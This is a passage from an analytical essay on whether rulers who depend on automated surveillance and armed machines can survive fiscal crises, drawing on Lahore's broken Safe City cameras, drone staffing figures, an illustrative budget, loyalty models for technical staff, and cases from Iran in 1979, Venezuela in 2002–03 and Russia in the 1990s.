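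Their main example is China's health-code system, which gave people a green, yellow or red status during the pandemic. In 2022 officials in Henan province reportedly turned the codes of bank depositors red to stop them travelling to a protest over frozen accounts. That November people protested against lockdowns in several cities, holding blank sheets of paper, and on 7 December the government dropped many of the controls. In Iran, street cameras used to identify women without headscarves did not end disobedience of the headscarf rule or stop millions from joining the protests of January 2026.

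These cases are good evidence that people protest under heavy surveillance, but weaker evidence that seeing the surveillance fail made them lose their fear, since they may have protested while still afraid. Anastasopoulos and Lian also cite research on "algorithm aversion", the finding that people become less willing to rely on an algorithm after watching it make mistakes. But people can't opt out of a police camera the way they can stop using a forecasting tool. A system known to flag innocent people might frighten them more, but it also gives them less reason to behave, because good behaviour no longer protects them.

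Neither government fell. Chinese police detained some of the protesters as the controls were lifted, and in Iran the killings of January 2026 ended the protests that the cameras had not prevented. Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI works well for narrower tasks, such as confirming the identity of someone the police already suspect. A broken camera can't do even that, so a government with an unfunded system has more to hide than one with the working systems they describe.

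### The Anarkali bombing, January 2022

On 20 January 2022 a bomb in Lahore's Anarkali market killed three people and wounded about 30. According to ARY News' *LEAs yet to arrest terrorist who planted explosives at Anarkali bazar*, footage showed a man in a tracksuit, face mask and cap entering the market at 1:04 pm with the device in a bag. He then took a rickshaw to the vegetable market. Dawn's *Anarkali blast probe* (2022) reported that private cameras had filmed him leaving, but investigators lost him after the vegetable market because some of the police's Safe City cameras weren't working, so they had to trace eight trucks that had left the market. The Friday Times reported that the Safe City camera positioned to film him planting the bomb was also offline.

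An official told Dawn that investigators were surprised to find so many cameras dead and that the faults had gone unreported. But newspapers had been reporting the faults for two years, and the authority's chief had admitted some of them to Ali 11 months before the bombing. Either the news had never reached the officers who depended on the cameras, or they were claiming surprise to shift the blame. On most days nobody needs the picture from a particular camera, so a broken one can go unnoticed until a crime happens in front of it.

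The same source described other faults that a count of cameras would miss. Recent rain had knocked out 92 of the network's 101 mobile data towers because they had no backup power. At the emergency call centre for the whole province, seven computer systems were out of order, and the other 33 had broken headphones or none.

The exposure changed surprisingly little. It wasn't the first, since the cameras had also failed to produce images of an earlier bombing outside the Arfa Kareem Tower, according to The News' *Unsafe city*. Dawn reported that in May 2022 the police announced two arrests for the Anarkali bombing and partly credited Safe City footage, a claim that helped restore the system's reputation. In September, with many of the old cameras still broken, the authority's chief told Ilyas that it was installing 550 cameras at 150 more places. Whatever his reasons, an authority that wants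 people to feel watched may prefer buying new cameras to repairing old ones, because passers-by can't see a repair.

No one measured whether people in Lahore feared the cameras less after Huawei stopped maintenance. They may never have feared them much. Police figures cited by Ali show that criminal incidents rose from about 82,400 in 2018 to 84,000 in 2019, before maintenance stopped.

### When slow decay ends in sudden collapse

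Secrecy can keep a ruler in power after his machines have become too few to protect him. In the earlier example, he starts with 8,000 machines, loses 25% a year and needs 4,000 to defeat a challenge. His holdout time is 2.8 years, but people may go on obeying for longer if nobody outside knows how many machines have failed. If they learn the true number after two years, he still has about 4,900 machines and can defeat a challenge. After four years he has about 2,900 and can't. The extra time therefore comes with a greater risk that the first serious challenge will remove him from power.

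How likely he is to find out in time depends on how often something tests the system. Let *h* be the average number of revealing events a year, such as bombings, blackouts or riots. If they happen at random, the chance that none occurs before the force falls to its minimum is e^(−*hT*), which works out as

(*K* / *N*₀)^(*h* / *λ*).

With one such event every two years, the chance that the ruler won't learn the truth while he still has enough machines is 1 in 4. With one every ten years, it is about 3 in 4. Neglecting maintenance is therefore especially dangerous in a frightened country, because the better the broken cameras deter people, the fewer tests the ruler gets. He can avoid this danger by checking cameras at random. It is greatest for a ruler who trusts his officials' summaries, and even one who learns the truth may fail to act on it, as happened in Lahore.

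The public's response to an exposure depends on how many people were hiding their discontent. In one of Kuran's examples, if people expect less than 20% of the public to side with the opposition, the opposition dies away, and if they expect more, it grows until it includes everyone. (He weights people by influence, so an officer in the capital counts for more than a farmer in a remote village.) Fear of punishment helps keep that tipping point high. News that the cameras have stopped working lowers the fear for everyone on the same day, much as a missed payday lowers every soldier's threshold for mutiny. If the tipping point falls to zero, the calm ends even if nobody organises a revolt. But in another of his examples, where few people are privately discontented, opposition becomes much less risky and still settles at only 5%.

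Lahore fits the second example better, since nobody has suggested that the cameras kept its people obedient. In Iran in January 2026, people were discontented and fear of the cameras did not keep them at home, but the regime still had enough men willing to shoot. A ruler with an automated force would need enough working armed machines to do the same. If he has maintained those and let only the cameras decay, he may keep power by massacring protesters when people discover the decay, but if he has neglected both, he has no force left to use against them.

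A ruler also can't repair the enforcement system in time once crowds have formed. Even Lahore's quick partial recovery in 2020 took weeks, while the crowds in Petrograd needed four days.

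## What a maintenance cadre costs

A ruler who wants machines ready when a crowd forms has to employ people to maintain them in the years before. The second premise is that these workers are few enough to pay in full during a crisis. Nobody knows how many technicians it would take to maintain machines that replaced an army. The nearest evidence comes from armed forces that fly drones, where removing the pilot from the aircraft has reduced staff by less than one might expect from the word "unmanned".

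### How many people a drone needs

In 2023 Major General Michael McCurry, who ran the US Army's aviation school, complained that "our 'unmanned' formations are larger than our manned formations". Breaking Defense's *‘Unmanned’ drones take too many humans to operate, says top Army aviator* reported that, by his count, a company that flies Apache attack helicopters has just over 30 people and one that flies Grey Eagles, large armed drones that need a runway, has 135 or more. Two people usually control each drone from a ground station, while others repair it and study the hours of footage it sends back. Some do manual jobs such as driving trucks, according to Business Insider.

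McCurry's ratio of more than four to one may exaggerate the difference, though, because a company is an administrative unit. The 30 don't include any mechanics who overhaul Apaches but serve in a neighbouring company.

The staff behind the US Air Force's drone patrols are easier to count because each patrol has a single task, keeping one aircraft over one area day and night. A patrol by the Reaper, a large armed drone, or its predecessor, the Predator, takes four aircraft and about 108 people, according to *Rethinking the Role of Remotely Crewed Systems in the Future Force*, a 2021 brief from the Washington think tank CSIS. Of these people, 49 work in mission control at a home base and 59 at an airfield nearer the target. More than half of the 108 are maintainers.

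Many of the others are there to cover shifts. Mission control needs ten pilots and ten sensor operators to keep one of each always on duty. Someone who works 40 hours covers less than a quarter of the 168 hours in a week, and crews also need rest, leave and training. Another three pilots and three sensor operators handle takeoffs and landings at the airfield, because a satellite signal takes about half a second to reach the drone and return, which is too long a delay for landing by hand.

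CSIS didn't count the people who look at the images. The Guardian's *Staffing to operate a drone patrol of a single area* (2015) did, listing 30 people for the video and 12 for intercepted signals. Its groups total more than 200 people for one 24-hour patrol, about twice the CSIS figure. A ruler who wants to know what a crowd is doing needs people to look at the images unless software does that job.

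Difficult conditions increase the number of people needed. Niles's *Unmanned Aircraft Need Too Many People Says Air Force Commander* reports that Lieutenant General James Slife, then head of the Air Force's special operations command, doubted that the Reaper suited remote airfields. It could fly for 32 hours, but it needed one ground crew for takeoff and landing and another to run a mobile air conditioner that cooled its electronics.

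Cameras on poles need fewer people. The 140 staff whom Keltron withdrew from its control rooms in Kerala served 726 cameras, about five cameras per person. But cameras can only detect a crowd, and the ruler would still need something to send in response.

### Why drones can still look cheap

CSIS nevertheless found that drones have lower personnel and operating costs than crewed surveillance aircraft, both per aircraft and per flying hour. This is partly because crewed surveillance planes are among the most expensive aircraft to staff. The advantage per aircraft disappears when drones are compared with fighters. A Reaper's personnel cost about as much as an F-22's, and a Predator's about as much as an F-16's.

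The Reaper's advantage per flying hour comes from flying more. At its peak, the average Reaper flew almost 1,500 hours a year, while most crewed surveillance aircraft flew 400 to 800. Suppose two aircraft each need staff who cost $3 million a year. If one flies 1,500 hours and the other 500, the same payroll works out to $2,000 an hour for the first and $6,000 for the second. McCurry counted the people in a unit and CSIS divided their cost by flying hours, so both can be right.

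A low cost per hour doesn't help a ruler in a fiscal crisis meet his payroll. CSIS itself found no overall saving in people or money, because commanders responded to the drones by asking for more flights. The U-2 spy plane flew about 16,000 to 17,000 hours a year from 2010 to 2017, even as the Global Hawk, a drone that does much of the same work, passed 32,000. General Atomics, which makes the Reaper, helped pay for the CSIS brief, so the finding that drones saved nothing overall is probably more trustworthy than the favourable ones.

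### Drone forces in Ukraine and Russia

The small drones that dominate the war in Ukraine need no runway and cost far less than a Reaper. The best evidence in favour of a small cadre comes from Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces, a separate branch for drone warfare. Radio Svoboda, the Ukrainian service of Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty, reported in June 2026 that the branch had 2.5% of the armed forces' personnel and made 35% of the hits on enemy targets.

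It overstates the case, because many drone crews serve in other branches. Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, said that every line battalion has a drone company and every brigade has a drone battalion, according to Censor.NET's *About 60% of damage on front line is caused by drones*. Their hits are part of the other 65%. Infantry still hold the trenches, which drones can't do.

Russia's drone force is growing fast. In The Kyiv Independent's *Russia 'ripping off' Ukraine's drone forces success, Unmanned Systems Forces commander says* (2026), Robert Brovdi, who leads Ukraine's drone branch, said that Russia had 86,000 drone personnel at the start of 2026 and 114,000 by 1 May, and was aiming for 168,000 by the end of the year. *Russia plans to increase its Unmanned Systems Forces to 165,500* (Terajima, 2026) reported that Syrskyi put the force at 101,000 in April. The two officers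 probably rely on the same Ukrainian intelligence, so their agreement is weak confirmation. Reports on the force's structure also suggest growth, though they give no headcount. Defence24's *Putin’s last chance?* reported that Russia planned one drone regiment for each military district, then began turning those regiments into brigades. By November, Militarnyi's *Russia Establishes Unmanned Systems Forces* (2026) listed eight brigades and several more whose chain of command was unclear.

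Most of these 168,000 people are probably crews rather than engineers. Ukraine trains drone pilots in two to six weeks, according to the news agency RBC-Ukraine, so a ruler could pay crews roughly what he pays soldiers. But that many people on soldiers' wages would amount to an army, and they could mutiny over unpaid wages. He could avoid that only if the drones needed far fewer people.

There is some doubt about how far that can go. In *Teaching the humans in the loop*, Matlack and Gill (2026) report that interviewees in Ukraine repeatedly attributed up to 80% of a mission's success to the pilot's skill. The interviewees included trainers and manufacturers, some of whom sell training, and they gave the estimate in 2025, when drones were less autonomous than they are now.

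### What AI can take over

AI is quickly reducing the number of operators that drones need. *One pilot, five bombers* (Mukhina, 2026) describes how Lasar's Group, a Ukrainian drone unit, lets one operator run a raid by five bombers. In Afghanistan, Reapers needed pilots with a direct radio link for takeoff and landing (Task & Purpose). They can now do both automatically, and one operator can control up to three of them, according to *MQ-9 Reaper* (Air & Space Forces Magazine).

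These changes save less labor than they seem to. Automatic takeoff and landing removes six of the 108 people in the CSIS count. If each crew in mission control flies three aircraft instead of one, the 20 pilots and sensor operators for each patrol fall to about seven. That leaves 89 people, a cut of 18%. Even if software replaced every pilot and sensor operator, 82 people would remain, and most of them do repairs.

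The saving could be larger among analysts. Video-search software, like the programs Chinese police are adding to their old cameras, could do much of the work of the 30 people watching one patrol's footage, although someone still has to check its alerts.

The effect of AI on the maintenance cadre depends on whether the work is on software or hardware. A programmer who fixes a fault in a face-recognition program can send the fix to 8,000 cameras as easily as to 800. The number of programmers therefore depends mostly on how many different systems the ruler runs, and tools such as Cursor already let each programmer do more. Mechanics have to replace lenses one camera at a time, so twice as many cameras need about twice as many mechanics. A better AI model doesn't change that unless it can control a robot that does the repairs.

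Two things limit the saving on software. Opponents adapt, so the programs need constant changes. Matlack and Gill estimate that a drone built today will be vulnerable to new jamming and other countermeasures within six months. Some software faults also need physical work to fix, as CrowdStrike's faulty update did.

AI has changed physical repair least. *Inside the Ukrainian drone unit controlling Russian-occupied Crimea's highways* (Kyiv Independent, 2026) describes a launch site in southern Ukraine where the pilots could be anywhere in the country, but a crew on site assembled the drones by headlamp, armed them, started the petrol engines and lifted each one, the size of a small car, onto a catapult. Ground robots come back from missions dirty and damaged, and RBC-Ukraine reported that the front increasingly needs specialists who understand mechanics, electronics and robotics together. At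 least in this war, using more robots has increased the demand for people who can fix them.

In 2021, CSIS suggested two ways to reduce repair work. Software could predict which parts are about to fail, so that mechanics waste less time on inspections, and robots could do some routine servicing if engineers designed the machines for it. If general-purpose robots became good mechanics, this part of the argument would change a great deal, though someone would still have to repair the robots.

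A cheaper option is to stop repairing drones. *Realizing the Promise of the Drone Revolution* (Osburg, Lathrop et al., 2026) describes drones that cost orders of magnitude less than traditional military equipment, so an army can afford to lose them. An army that throws away broken drones needs few mechanics but has to keep buying replacements. This moves money from wages to purchases, and in a crisis a ruler may find purchases harder to pay for than wages.

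### An illustrative budget

This invented budget uses round numbers to show how a crisis affects each kind of force. One ruler has an army of 300,000 soldiers who each earn $3,000 a year. Another has a machine force with equipment worth $5 billion. He employs 5,000 technicians at $60,000 a year each and spends 10% of the equipment's price every year on upkeep (parts, power, data links and outside services). The budget leaves out the army's own equipment, which would add somewhat to the army's cost.

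| | Army | Machine force |
|---|---|---|
| Pay in a normal year | $900m | $300m |
| Upkeep in a normal year | none counted | $500m |
| Total | $900m | $800m |
| Share of pay he can meet with $360m | 40% | 100% |
| Share of upkeep he can meet with the rest | none counted | 12% |

If a crisis leaves each ruler with $360 million, the first can pay his soldiers 40% of their wages. The second can pay his technicians in full, which takes $300 million, and cover 12% of the upkeep with the remaining $60 million. He can therefore keep his technicians loyal, if full pay is enough for that, but he can't afford to keep his machines working. By the decay formula, if machines fail at a rate of 25% a year and he needs half of them, his force holds out for about 3.4 years with 12% of its normal repairs, compared with 2.8 years with none.

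Even that is optimistic, because some upkeep can't be postponed. If electricity, data links and software services make up a quarter of the $500 million, they cost $125 million a year. He would have to switch off half the machines to afford to run the other half, and he would have no money left for spare parts.

The salary is high because such people are hard to find. Even the well-funded US Air Force had 20% of its drone pilot posts and 28% of its sensor operator posts vacant in September 2019, according to CSIS. If the ruler can hire technicians for $20,000 each, their pay falls to $100 million and upkeep gets 52% of what it needs. If he needs 6,000 technicians at $60,000 each, their pay takes the whole $360 million.

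A cadre of 5,000 may also be too small. At the Air Force's staffing levels, 5,000 people could keep about 46 Reapers in the air around the clock, or fewer than 25 if the 5,000 included the analysts. Whether that could replace 300,000 soldiers depends on the country, but 25 drones would leave most of a large country unwatched. If 1,000 of the 5,000 work on software and AI replaces all of them, the ruler saves $60 million. That doubles the money for upkeep, but only to 24% of what he needs.

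Paying everyone in full is also a poor way to keep the machines working, because most of the technicians would have no parts to fit. The ruler could instead cut payroll and upkeep by the same proportion. With 45% of his normal budget, he could keep 2,250 technicians and buy 45% of the normal upkeep. If those technicians can do 45% of the repairs, the force would last 9.6 years instead of 3.4. But he would have to dismiss 2,750 people who know how his security system works, which would give his technicians more reason to turn against him. The second premise doesn't account for this choice.

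The machine force is not clearly cheaper in good years either. It saves $100 million a year compared with the army, so the ruler would need 50 years to recover the $5 billion he spent on equipment. If the equipment lasts ten years, replacing it would cost another $500 million a year. The advantage is that machines he bought in good years still work in a crisis, whereas he has to keep paying soldiers for them to work.

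### Whether 10% is a realistic upkeep share

Lahore's camera authority said it needed 1.4 billion rupees a year. That is 7% of the highest project cost Dawn has published, 20 billion rupees, and 12% of the lowest. The authority's figure seems to include salaries, so upkeep as the budget more narrowly defines it was probably less.

Storage alone can take a large part of this. In Kochi, storing footage would cost about 175,000 rupees a year for each police camera. Kerala's traffic camera system cost about 3.2 million rupees per camera, including control rooms. If Kochi's cameras cost as much, storage would add more than 5% of their price each year. They were probably simpler and cheaper, which would make the share higher.

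A common American rule of thumb is that operating and supporting a weapon accounts for about 70% of its lifetime cost, or about 8% of the purchase price each year over a 30-year life. These figures include fuel and crews' pay, so this is another loose comparison.

Robots and drones may need much more. The $100,000 humanoid robot in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* had running costs and depreciation of 25% a year. If countermeasures made a fleet of battlefield drones worthless after six months, the worst case implied by Matlack and Gill's estimate, replacing it would cost twice its purchase price every year. Unarmed protesters can't jam drones the way an army can, so a ruler who uses drones only at home would spend less.

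The table applies these shares to the $5 billion force, with the technicians' pay unchanged at $300 million.

| Yearly upkeep as a share of equipment price | Upkeep in a normal year | Total cost in a normal year | Upkeep he can meet with $360m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | $350m | $650m | 17% |
| 10% | $500m | $800m | 12% |
| 12% | $600m | $900m | 10% |
| 25% | $1,250m | $1,550m | 5% |

Ten per cent is therefore a fair guess for cameras and long-lived military equipment, and probably too low for robots. At 12% the machine force costs as much as the army. At 25% it costs 72% more, so few rulers would choose it to save money. In every row the technicians get full pay and the machines get less than a fifth of the funding they need.

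### Parts that the ruler has to import

The budget is in dollars, but most rulers pay wages in their own currency, which often falls in a fiscal crisis. Suppose a ruler has 360 million crowns, an invented currency worth a dollar each when the crisis began. After he pays his technicians 300 million, he has 60 million left for imported parts. If the crown then falls to 50 cents, the 60 million buys only $30 million of parts, or 6% of what he needs instead of 12%.

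The ruler can print crowns to pay his staff, which causes inflation, but he can't print dollars. Inflation eventually erodes the technicians' pay too, and keeping it worth $60,000 each would take 600 million crowns, more than his whole budget. Engineers who can find work abroad are more likely than conscripts to think of their pay in dollars, so the cadre may be cheap only while its members accept the local currency.

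Building the machines at home helps only if the parts are also local. Ukraine can make about ten million drones a year, according to the Kyiv School of Economics. It cites a study of companies that make drones, electronic warfare equipment and other systems, in which only 38% of the companies got more than half of their components from Ukraine or the West. Many of the rest depend on China for items such as circuit boards and cameras. In March 2025 one company, Vyriy Drone, presented a first batch of 1,000 drones made entirely from Ukrainian components. So a state can replace imported parts, but Ukraine had been at war for three years by then and had strong reasons to try.

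A falling currency helps a ruler who earns dollars directly to maintain his machines, as long as the technicians accept their crowns. If the $360 million comes from oil, a fall in the crown halves the dollar cost of the technicians to $150 million and leaves $210 million for imported parts, which is 42% of normal upkeep. He can also buy parts before paying people, as Iran may have done in 2026. But a blockade that stops the tankers cuts off both his revenue and his supply of dollars, and the imported parts may not get through even if he can pay.

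## Whether a small technical cadre stays loyal

In the invented budget, a ruler in crisis could pay 5,000 technicians in full, but full pay might not keep them. A technician would also consider what he could earn elsewhere, what an opponent would give him to change sides, and whether the ruler will still be in power next year to pay him.

### The loyalty condition

Let *w* be the technician's yearly pay and *u* what he could earn in another job. The difference, *w* − *u*, is his *premium*. A premium that arrives every year for ever is worth (*w* − *u*) / *r* today, where *r* is his discount rate, the rate at which he marks down future money. (Earlier, *r* stood for repairs.) At a rate of 0.1, a dollar a year for ever is worth ten dollars now. But he gets the premium only if the ruler survives, and he puts the chance of that at *s*. On the other side is *B*, his one-off gain from defecting,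 perhaps a bribe or the goodwill of the next government. He stays if

*s* × (*w* − *u*) / *r* ≥ *B*.

The ruler therefore has to pay him a premium of at least *r* × *B* / *s* to keep him. If *B* is $100,000 and *r* is 0.1, that is about $11,000 a year above his outside wage when *s* is 0.9, and about $33,000 when *s* is 0.3. The premium is highest when the regime looks weakest, which in a fiscal crisis is also when the ruler has the least money.

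This is enough to push the wage bill above the invented budget. Suppose the technicians earn $60,000 and could earn $45,000 elsewhere. The $15,000 premium keeps them as long as they think the ruler has at least a two-in-three chance of staying in power. If they come to think his chance is three in ten, he has to raise their pay to about $78,000. Employing 5,000 of them then costs $392 million, more than his whole crisis budget of $360 million, so he could lose them even if he paid every salary on time.

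A crisis can also help the ruler. If it lowers wages across the country, so that a technician could earn only $30,000 in another job, the same $60,000 salary carries a premium of $30,000 and keeps the technician until *s* falls to a third. This helps the ruler only with people who have to look for work within the country.

The formula assumes a single crisis that the ruler either survives or doesn't. If the technicians expect the same danger every year, the premium has to be much larger, because the ruler's overall chance of surviving falls with each year. The premium is about $21,000 if the chance of survival is 90% each year, and about $130,000, more than twice the salary, if it is 30%.

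The threat of punishment lowers the premium needed to keep a man loyal. If *p* is the chance that the ruler catches a defector and *L* is the defector's loss from punishment, then *s* × *p* × *L* is subtracted from *B*. The factor *s* is included because a ruler who has fallen can't punish anyone. With *p* at 0.2 and *L* at $400,000, the premium falls from $11,000 to about $3,000 when *s* is 0.9, but only from $33,000 to $25,000 when *s* is 0.3. Threats therefore replace a larger share of the premium in a strong regime than in a weak one.

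The technicians' choices also affect *s*. A technician who expects his colleagues to stay may put the ruler's chances at 0.9. If he expects them to leave, he may put them at 0.3, because nobody will be running the machines. With a premium of $20,000, he stays in the first case and leaves in the second. The same payroll could therefore keep the whole cadre or none of it, much as one company in the threshold model mutinied and a nearly identical one didn't.

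### Coups and standing aside

Economists have applied the same reasoning to armies. Amegashie (2014), in *Regime Spoiler or Regime Pawn*, summarises two models, one by Acemoglu, Ticchi and Vindigni and the other by Besley and Robinson. In both, an army strong enough to protect a ruler is strong enough to remove him, so he has to pay an *efficiency wage*, high enough that the soldiers would be worse off if they overthrew him. In Besley and Robinson's model, a ruler who can't credibly promise future wages keeps the army small instead. A ruler with an empty treasury can't make that promise, and a small technical cadre may come closest to solving his problem.

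Preventing a coup isn't always enough to keep a ruler in power. Amegashie separates a *no-coup constraint*, which the ruler meets if the army has no wish to overthrow him, from a *loyalty constraint*, which he meets if it will also fight for him when the public revolts. Amegashie's example of the first without the second is Egypt in 2011. The army probably wouldn't have removed Hosni Mubarak by itself, but when millions of people protested against him, it chose not to use force, and he had to step down.

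In Amegashie's set-up a revolt succeeds with probability *θ*_L if the army fights it and with the higher probability *θ*_H if the army stands aside. Fighting costs the army *μ*. If *G* is what the army would lose by the ruler's fall, fighting pays when

(*θ*_H − *θ*_L) × *G* ≥ *μ*.

The term in brackets is the difference the army makes to the revolt's chance of success. Suppose a technician takes the army's place, and the danger and shame of staying at his post during an uprising are as bad for him as losing $30,000. If well-maintained machines cut the revolt's chance of success from 0.8 to 0.2, he needs at least $50,000 at stake in the ruler's survival to stay. If neglected machines cut it only to 0.5, he needs $100,000. So a ruler who saves money on spare parts has to spend some of it later on keeping his technicians loyal. Amegashie finds something similar for armies. In one equilibrium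 of his model, the ruler pays a weaker army more than a stronger one, because a weak army needs more pay to be willing to fight.

His model assumes that each group acts as one person, which is a bold assumption for an army of 300,000 but more reasonable for 50 engineers in a control room.

Paine (2022), in *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma*, argues that rulers should worry less that competent soldiers will stage a coup than that they will fail to defend the regime. A competent army often survives a change of regime intact, so it has little reason to defend the old one. In his account, only a radical movement that threatens the whole elite makes such an army loyal. This seems even truer of technicians, because any new ruler will want the cameras to work. A technician who expects to keep his job under the next government has a very small *G*, and he can fail the current one without joining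 a plot, by calling in sick or working slowly during a crisis.

In two models of dictatorship, capable subordinates are a greater risk to the ruler. In Zakharov's *The Loyalty-Competence Trade-Off in Dictatorships and Outside Options for Subordinates* (2016), subordinates choose how loyal to be, and their loyalty determines the dictator's chance of survival. Capable ones have less reason to be loyal because they have better prospects under someone else. In Egorov and Sonin's *Dictators and Their Viziers* (2011), competent advisers are better at judging whether a plot will succeed, and so whether betrayal is safe, and weak dictators in particular prefer mediocre advisers.

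A ruler who can do without a brilliant minister still needs someone who understands his servers. That person reads the fault list first, and so knows what *s* really is while everyone else is still guessing.

### What smallness does

A small cadre costs less to vet and watch. If each person costs $2,000 a year, 5,000 technicians cost $10 million and 300,000 soldiers cost $600 million. The ruler can also concentrate his money on the few who could do the most damage. Perhaps 50 of the 5,000 could stop the whole system because they hold the passwords or know the central software. If an opponent offered each of those 50 a million dollars, the ruler would have to pay each one a premium of about $111,000 a year to outbid him when *s* is 0.9, and about $333,000 when it is 0.3. Even the higher premium would total less than $17 million a year, which he could afford.

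But the ruler has to know who the 50 are, and the other 4,950 will hear about it. In Côte d'Ivoire, the special forces mutinied because an earlier settlement had left them out.

A small cadre is cheap for an opponent to bribe as well as for the ruler to pay. Bribing 300,000 soldiers at $10,000 each would cost $3 billion, but bribing 50 engineers at $1 million each would cost only $50 million, so a hostile intelligence service or a rich exile could afford to try.

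Fifty people who share an office can also reach agreement more easily. They can learn each other's views in an afternoon, which soldiers in scattered Syrian outposts couldn't do. Whether this hurts the ruler depends on what those views are. A group that close will also notice an outsider making offers to its members.

A group's hold-up power depends less on its size than on how quickly its absence hurts and how long replacements take to learn the work. Technicians differ on both counts. If the people who repair cameras go on strike, the cameras fail slowly enough for the ruler to train others. The people who launch drones, renew certificates or run the central computers could stop the force in a day. Repair workers can also do damage quickly through sabotage, by wiping the machines they service instead of waiting for them to wear out.

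Iran's oil workers show that a large group can have hold-up power too. The Shah stayed in power through the mass demonstrations that began in January 1978, but the oil strikes from September 1978 to February 1979 paralysed his state, according to Jafari (2018) in *Oil, labour and revolution in Iran*. Tens of thousands of workers took part. Jafari argues that they knew how much they could disrupt the country, and that grievances from their own workplaces helped drive them to strike, whereas other accounts had credited political agitators. For a ruler who depends on oil revenue, these may be the technicians who matter most. Although they don't handle weapons, they can create the fiscal crisis that tests everyone else's loyalty.

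If a fifth of the technicians emigrate and repairs drop by a fifth, a force of 8,000 machines settles at 6,400, well above the 4,000 that the ruler needs. But repairs could drop by more than a fifth, because the technicians with the best offers abroad are likely to be the most skilled.

### Iran's air force technicians, 1979

The Homafaran maintained the aircraft of the Shah's air force, his favourite service. They are the closest historical match to a maintenance cadre that changed sides. *Khomeini's Incorporation of the Iranian Military* (Roberts 1996), a study for the US National Defense University, gives the best account of their terms of employment. They were civilians on contract who wore uniform and ranked between officers and non-commissioned officers. Their pay was good by military standards, but they got little respect, and officers and enlisted men both treated them as outsiders.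 The air force made them stay after their contracts had expired, although they could have earned much more in private industry.

That last clause makes *w* − *u* negative in the loyalty condition. However high the chance of survival, a negative premium gave the technicians no reason to stay, so the Shah was holding them by compulsion. He might not have seen it that way, because conscripts earned very little and the technicians would have seemed well looked after beside them. But the technicians were comparing themselves with engineers in Tehran. Roberts gives no salary figures, so the size of the gap is unknown.

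The Shah left Iran on 16 January 1979. On 3 February technicians joined the street demonstrations, and personnel at the Doshan-Tappeh air base refused to arm or service aircraft that might attack demonstrators, according to *The Iranian Air Force 1979-1982* (Frantzman 2005), a blog essay that draws mostly on books from the 1980s and early 1990s. On 8 February a group from the air force pledged allegiance to Ayatollah Khomeini at the school he was using as his headquarters. *The Air Force Salutes Their Leader*, a set of course notes from Williams College, calls this the first large-scale defection of military personnel in the uprising.

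Soldiers fired on technicians demonstrating for Khomeini at the Farahabad air base in Tehran on 10 February, and reports of the dead ranged from 20 to 70. The Imperial Guard attacked with tanks and helicopters, but officers, air force cadets and armed civilians joined the technicians, and the badly planned attack failed to dislodge them. The army then returned to barracks and declared itself neutral, and the prime minister the Shah had left behind resigned. Roberts calls the technicians, known as the Homafaran, the most important unit the revolutionaries won over, and decisive in the split that finished the army.

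Pay explains only part of this. The grievance about contracts must have been older than February 1979, and Roberts gives no sign that the technicians had missed a payday. But the regime's prospects had changed. The Shah had left the country, and Khomeini had come home on 1 February to enormous crowds. By the formula, with *B* as before, a technician who gave the monarchy one chance in ten of surviving would have needed a premium of $100,000 a year. Many technicians also seem to have wanted Khomeini to win. Religion, politics, resentment and money all gave them reasons to mutiny, and no one interviewed them in time to establish how much each counted.

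They also didn't bring down the regime alone. Roberts gives as much weight to soldiers who wouldn't shoot their countrymen and to commanders who couldn't act without the Shah. With a resolute ruler in Tehran, the Guard might have retaken the base. The case is still awkward for the second premise, because a small, well-paid cadre was among the first units to defect together, and it refused to work before it took up weapons.

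Later events support Paine. The new government shot generals, but within days of taking power it ordered the air force's technicians back to their units along with everyone else. According to Frantzman, when Iraq invaded in September 1980, the regime released imprisoned pilots and technicians because it couldn't fly without them. Many deserters also came back voluntarily. Technicians had less to fear from a change of ruler than commanders did.

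### Venezuela's oil strike, 2002–03

In December 2002, managers and professional staff at Petróleos de Venezuela (PDVSA), the state oil company, joined a general strike to force President Hugo Chávez to resign or hold an early vote. The strike lasted about two months. Within weeks, oil output fell from roughly three million barrels a day to a small fraction of that, and in the first quarter of 2003 the economy was about a quarter smaller than a year earlier.

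The government singled out the computer staff. INTESA, a joint venture between PDVSA and the American contractor SAIC, ran PDVSA's information systems, and ministers accused its employees of halting them and locking out the people who tried to restart the plants. It is hard to know how much of this was deliberate, because ministers made the accusation during a fight for power, and a system whose operators have stayed home can look a lot like a sabotaged one. The difference matters little to a ruler, since the pumps are idle either way.

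PDVSA's professionals were among the best-paid employees in the country, but this premium did not keep them at work. Their quarrel with Chávez was over who would run the company and the state. One reason the premium failed is that their salaries came from PDVSA, which would go on producing oil under any president, so they had little to lose if he fell and a good deal to lose from his reforms. Another is that he looked beatable, since a coup had removed him for two days in April 2002.

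They misjudged *s*. The army stayed with Chávez this time and took over tankers and terminals. Loyal employees, retired workers and soldiers restarted the wells and refineries, some of them by hand while the computers were down. Chávez dismissed about 18,000 people, nearly half the company's workforce. He won a recall referendum in 2004 and governed until he died in 2013.

The strike shows that a technical staff can stop a great deal, but also that a ruler can outlast it, with very heavy losses. Chávez survived because he had soldiers to send to the installations and thousands of people who already knew enough about the work to keep it going, though badly. A ruler who relies on automated enforcement might lack both. A cadre of 5,000, cut to the minimum to save wages, leaves no such reserve. However, an oil company has to run every day to be useful, while a ruler who needs his armed machines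 twice in ten years might not need them during a two-month strike.

### Russia's weapons scientists in the 1990s

Specialists do not always leave when they go unpaid. In the 1990s the Russian state ran months behind on wages at its nuclear laboratories, and inflation wiped out much of what the wages were worth, but most of the weapons scientists stayed in Russia and went on working. There were protests and strikes over arrears, and in October 1996 Vladimir Nechai, the director of the weapons laboratory at Snezhinsk in the Urals, shot himself after failing to get the money to pay his staff. Some people tried to sell their skills. In 1992 the Russian authorities stopped several dozen missile specialists at a Moscow airport on their way to North Korea.

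The best evidence of what such people were thinking is a survey of 602 Russian physicists, biologists and chemists, which Deborah Ball and Theodore Gerber reported in *Russian Scientists and Rogue States* (2005). About 20% said they would consider working in North Korea, Iran, Syria or Iraq. Scientists who had received Western grants were significantly less willing, which Ball and Gerber took as a sign that the aid programmes worked.

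The 20% is partly reassuring, since four in five wouldn't consider it even after a decade in which their state had treated them badly. But someone trying to build a bomb or break into a police network needs only a few of the fifth who would. The survey is also limited evidence for this question. It covered scientists with useful skills, many of whom had never worked on weapons, and respondents said what they would consider, not what they had done. It took place in the early 2000s, when the worst of the arrears were over, and left out anyone who had already emigrated for good.

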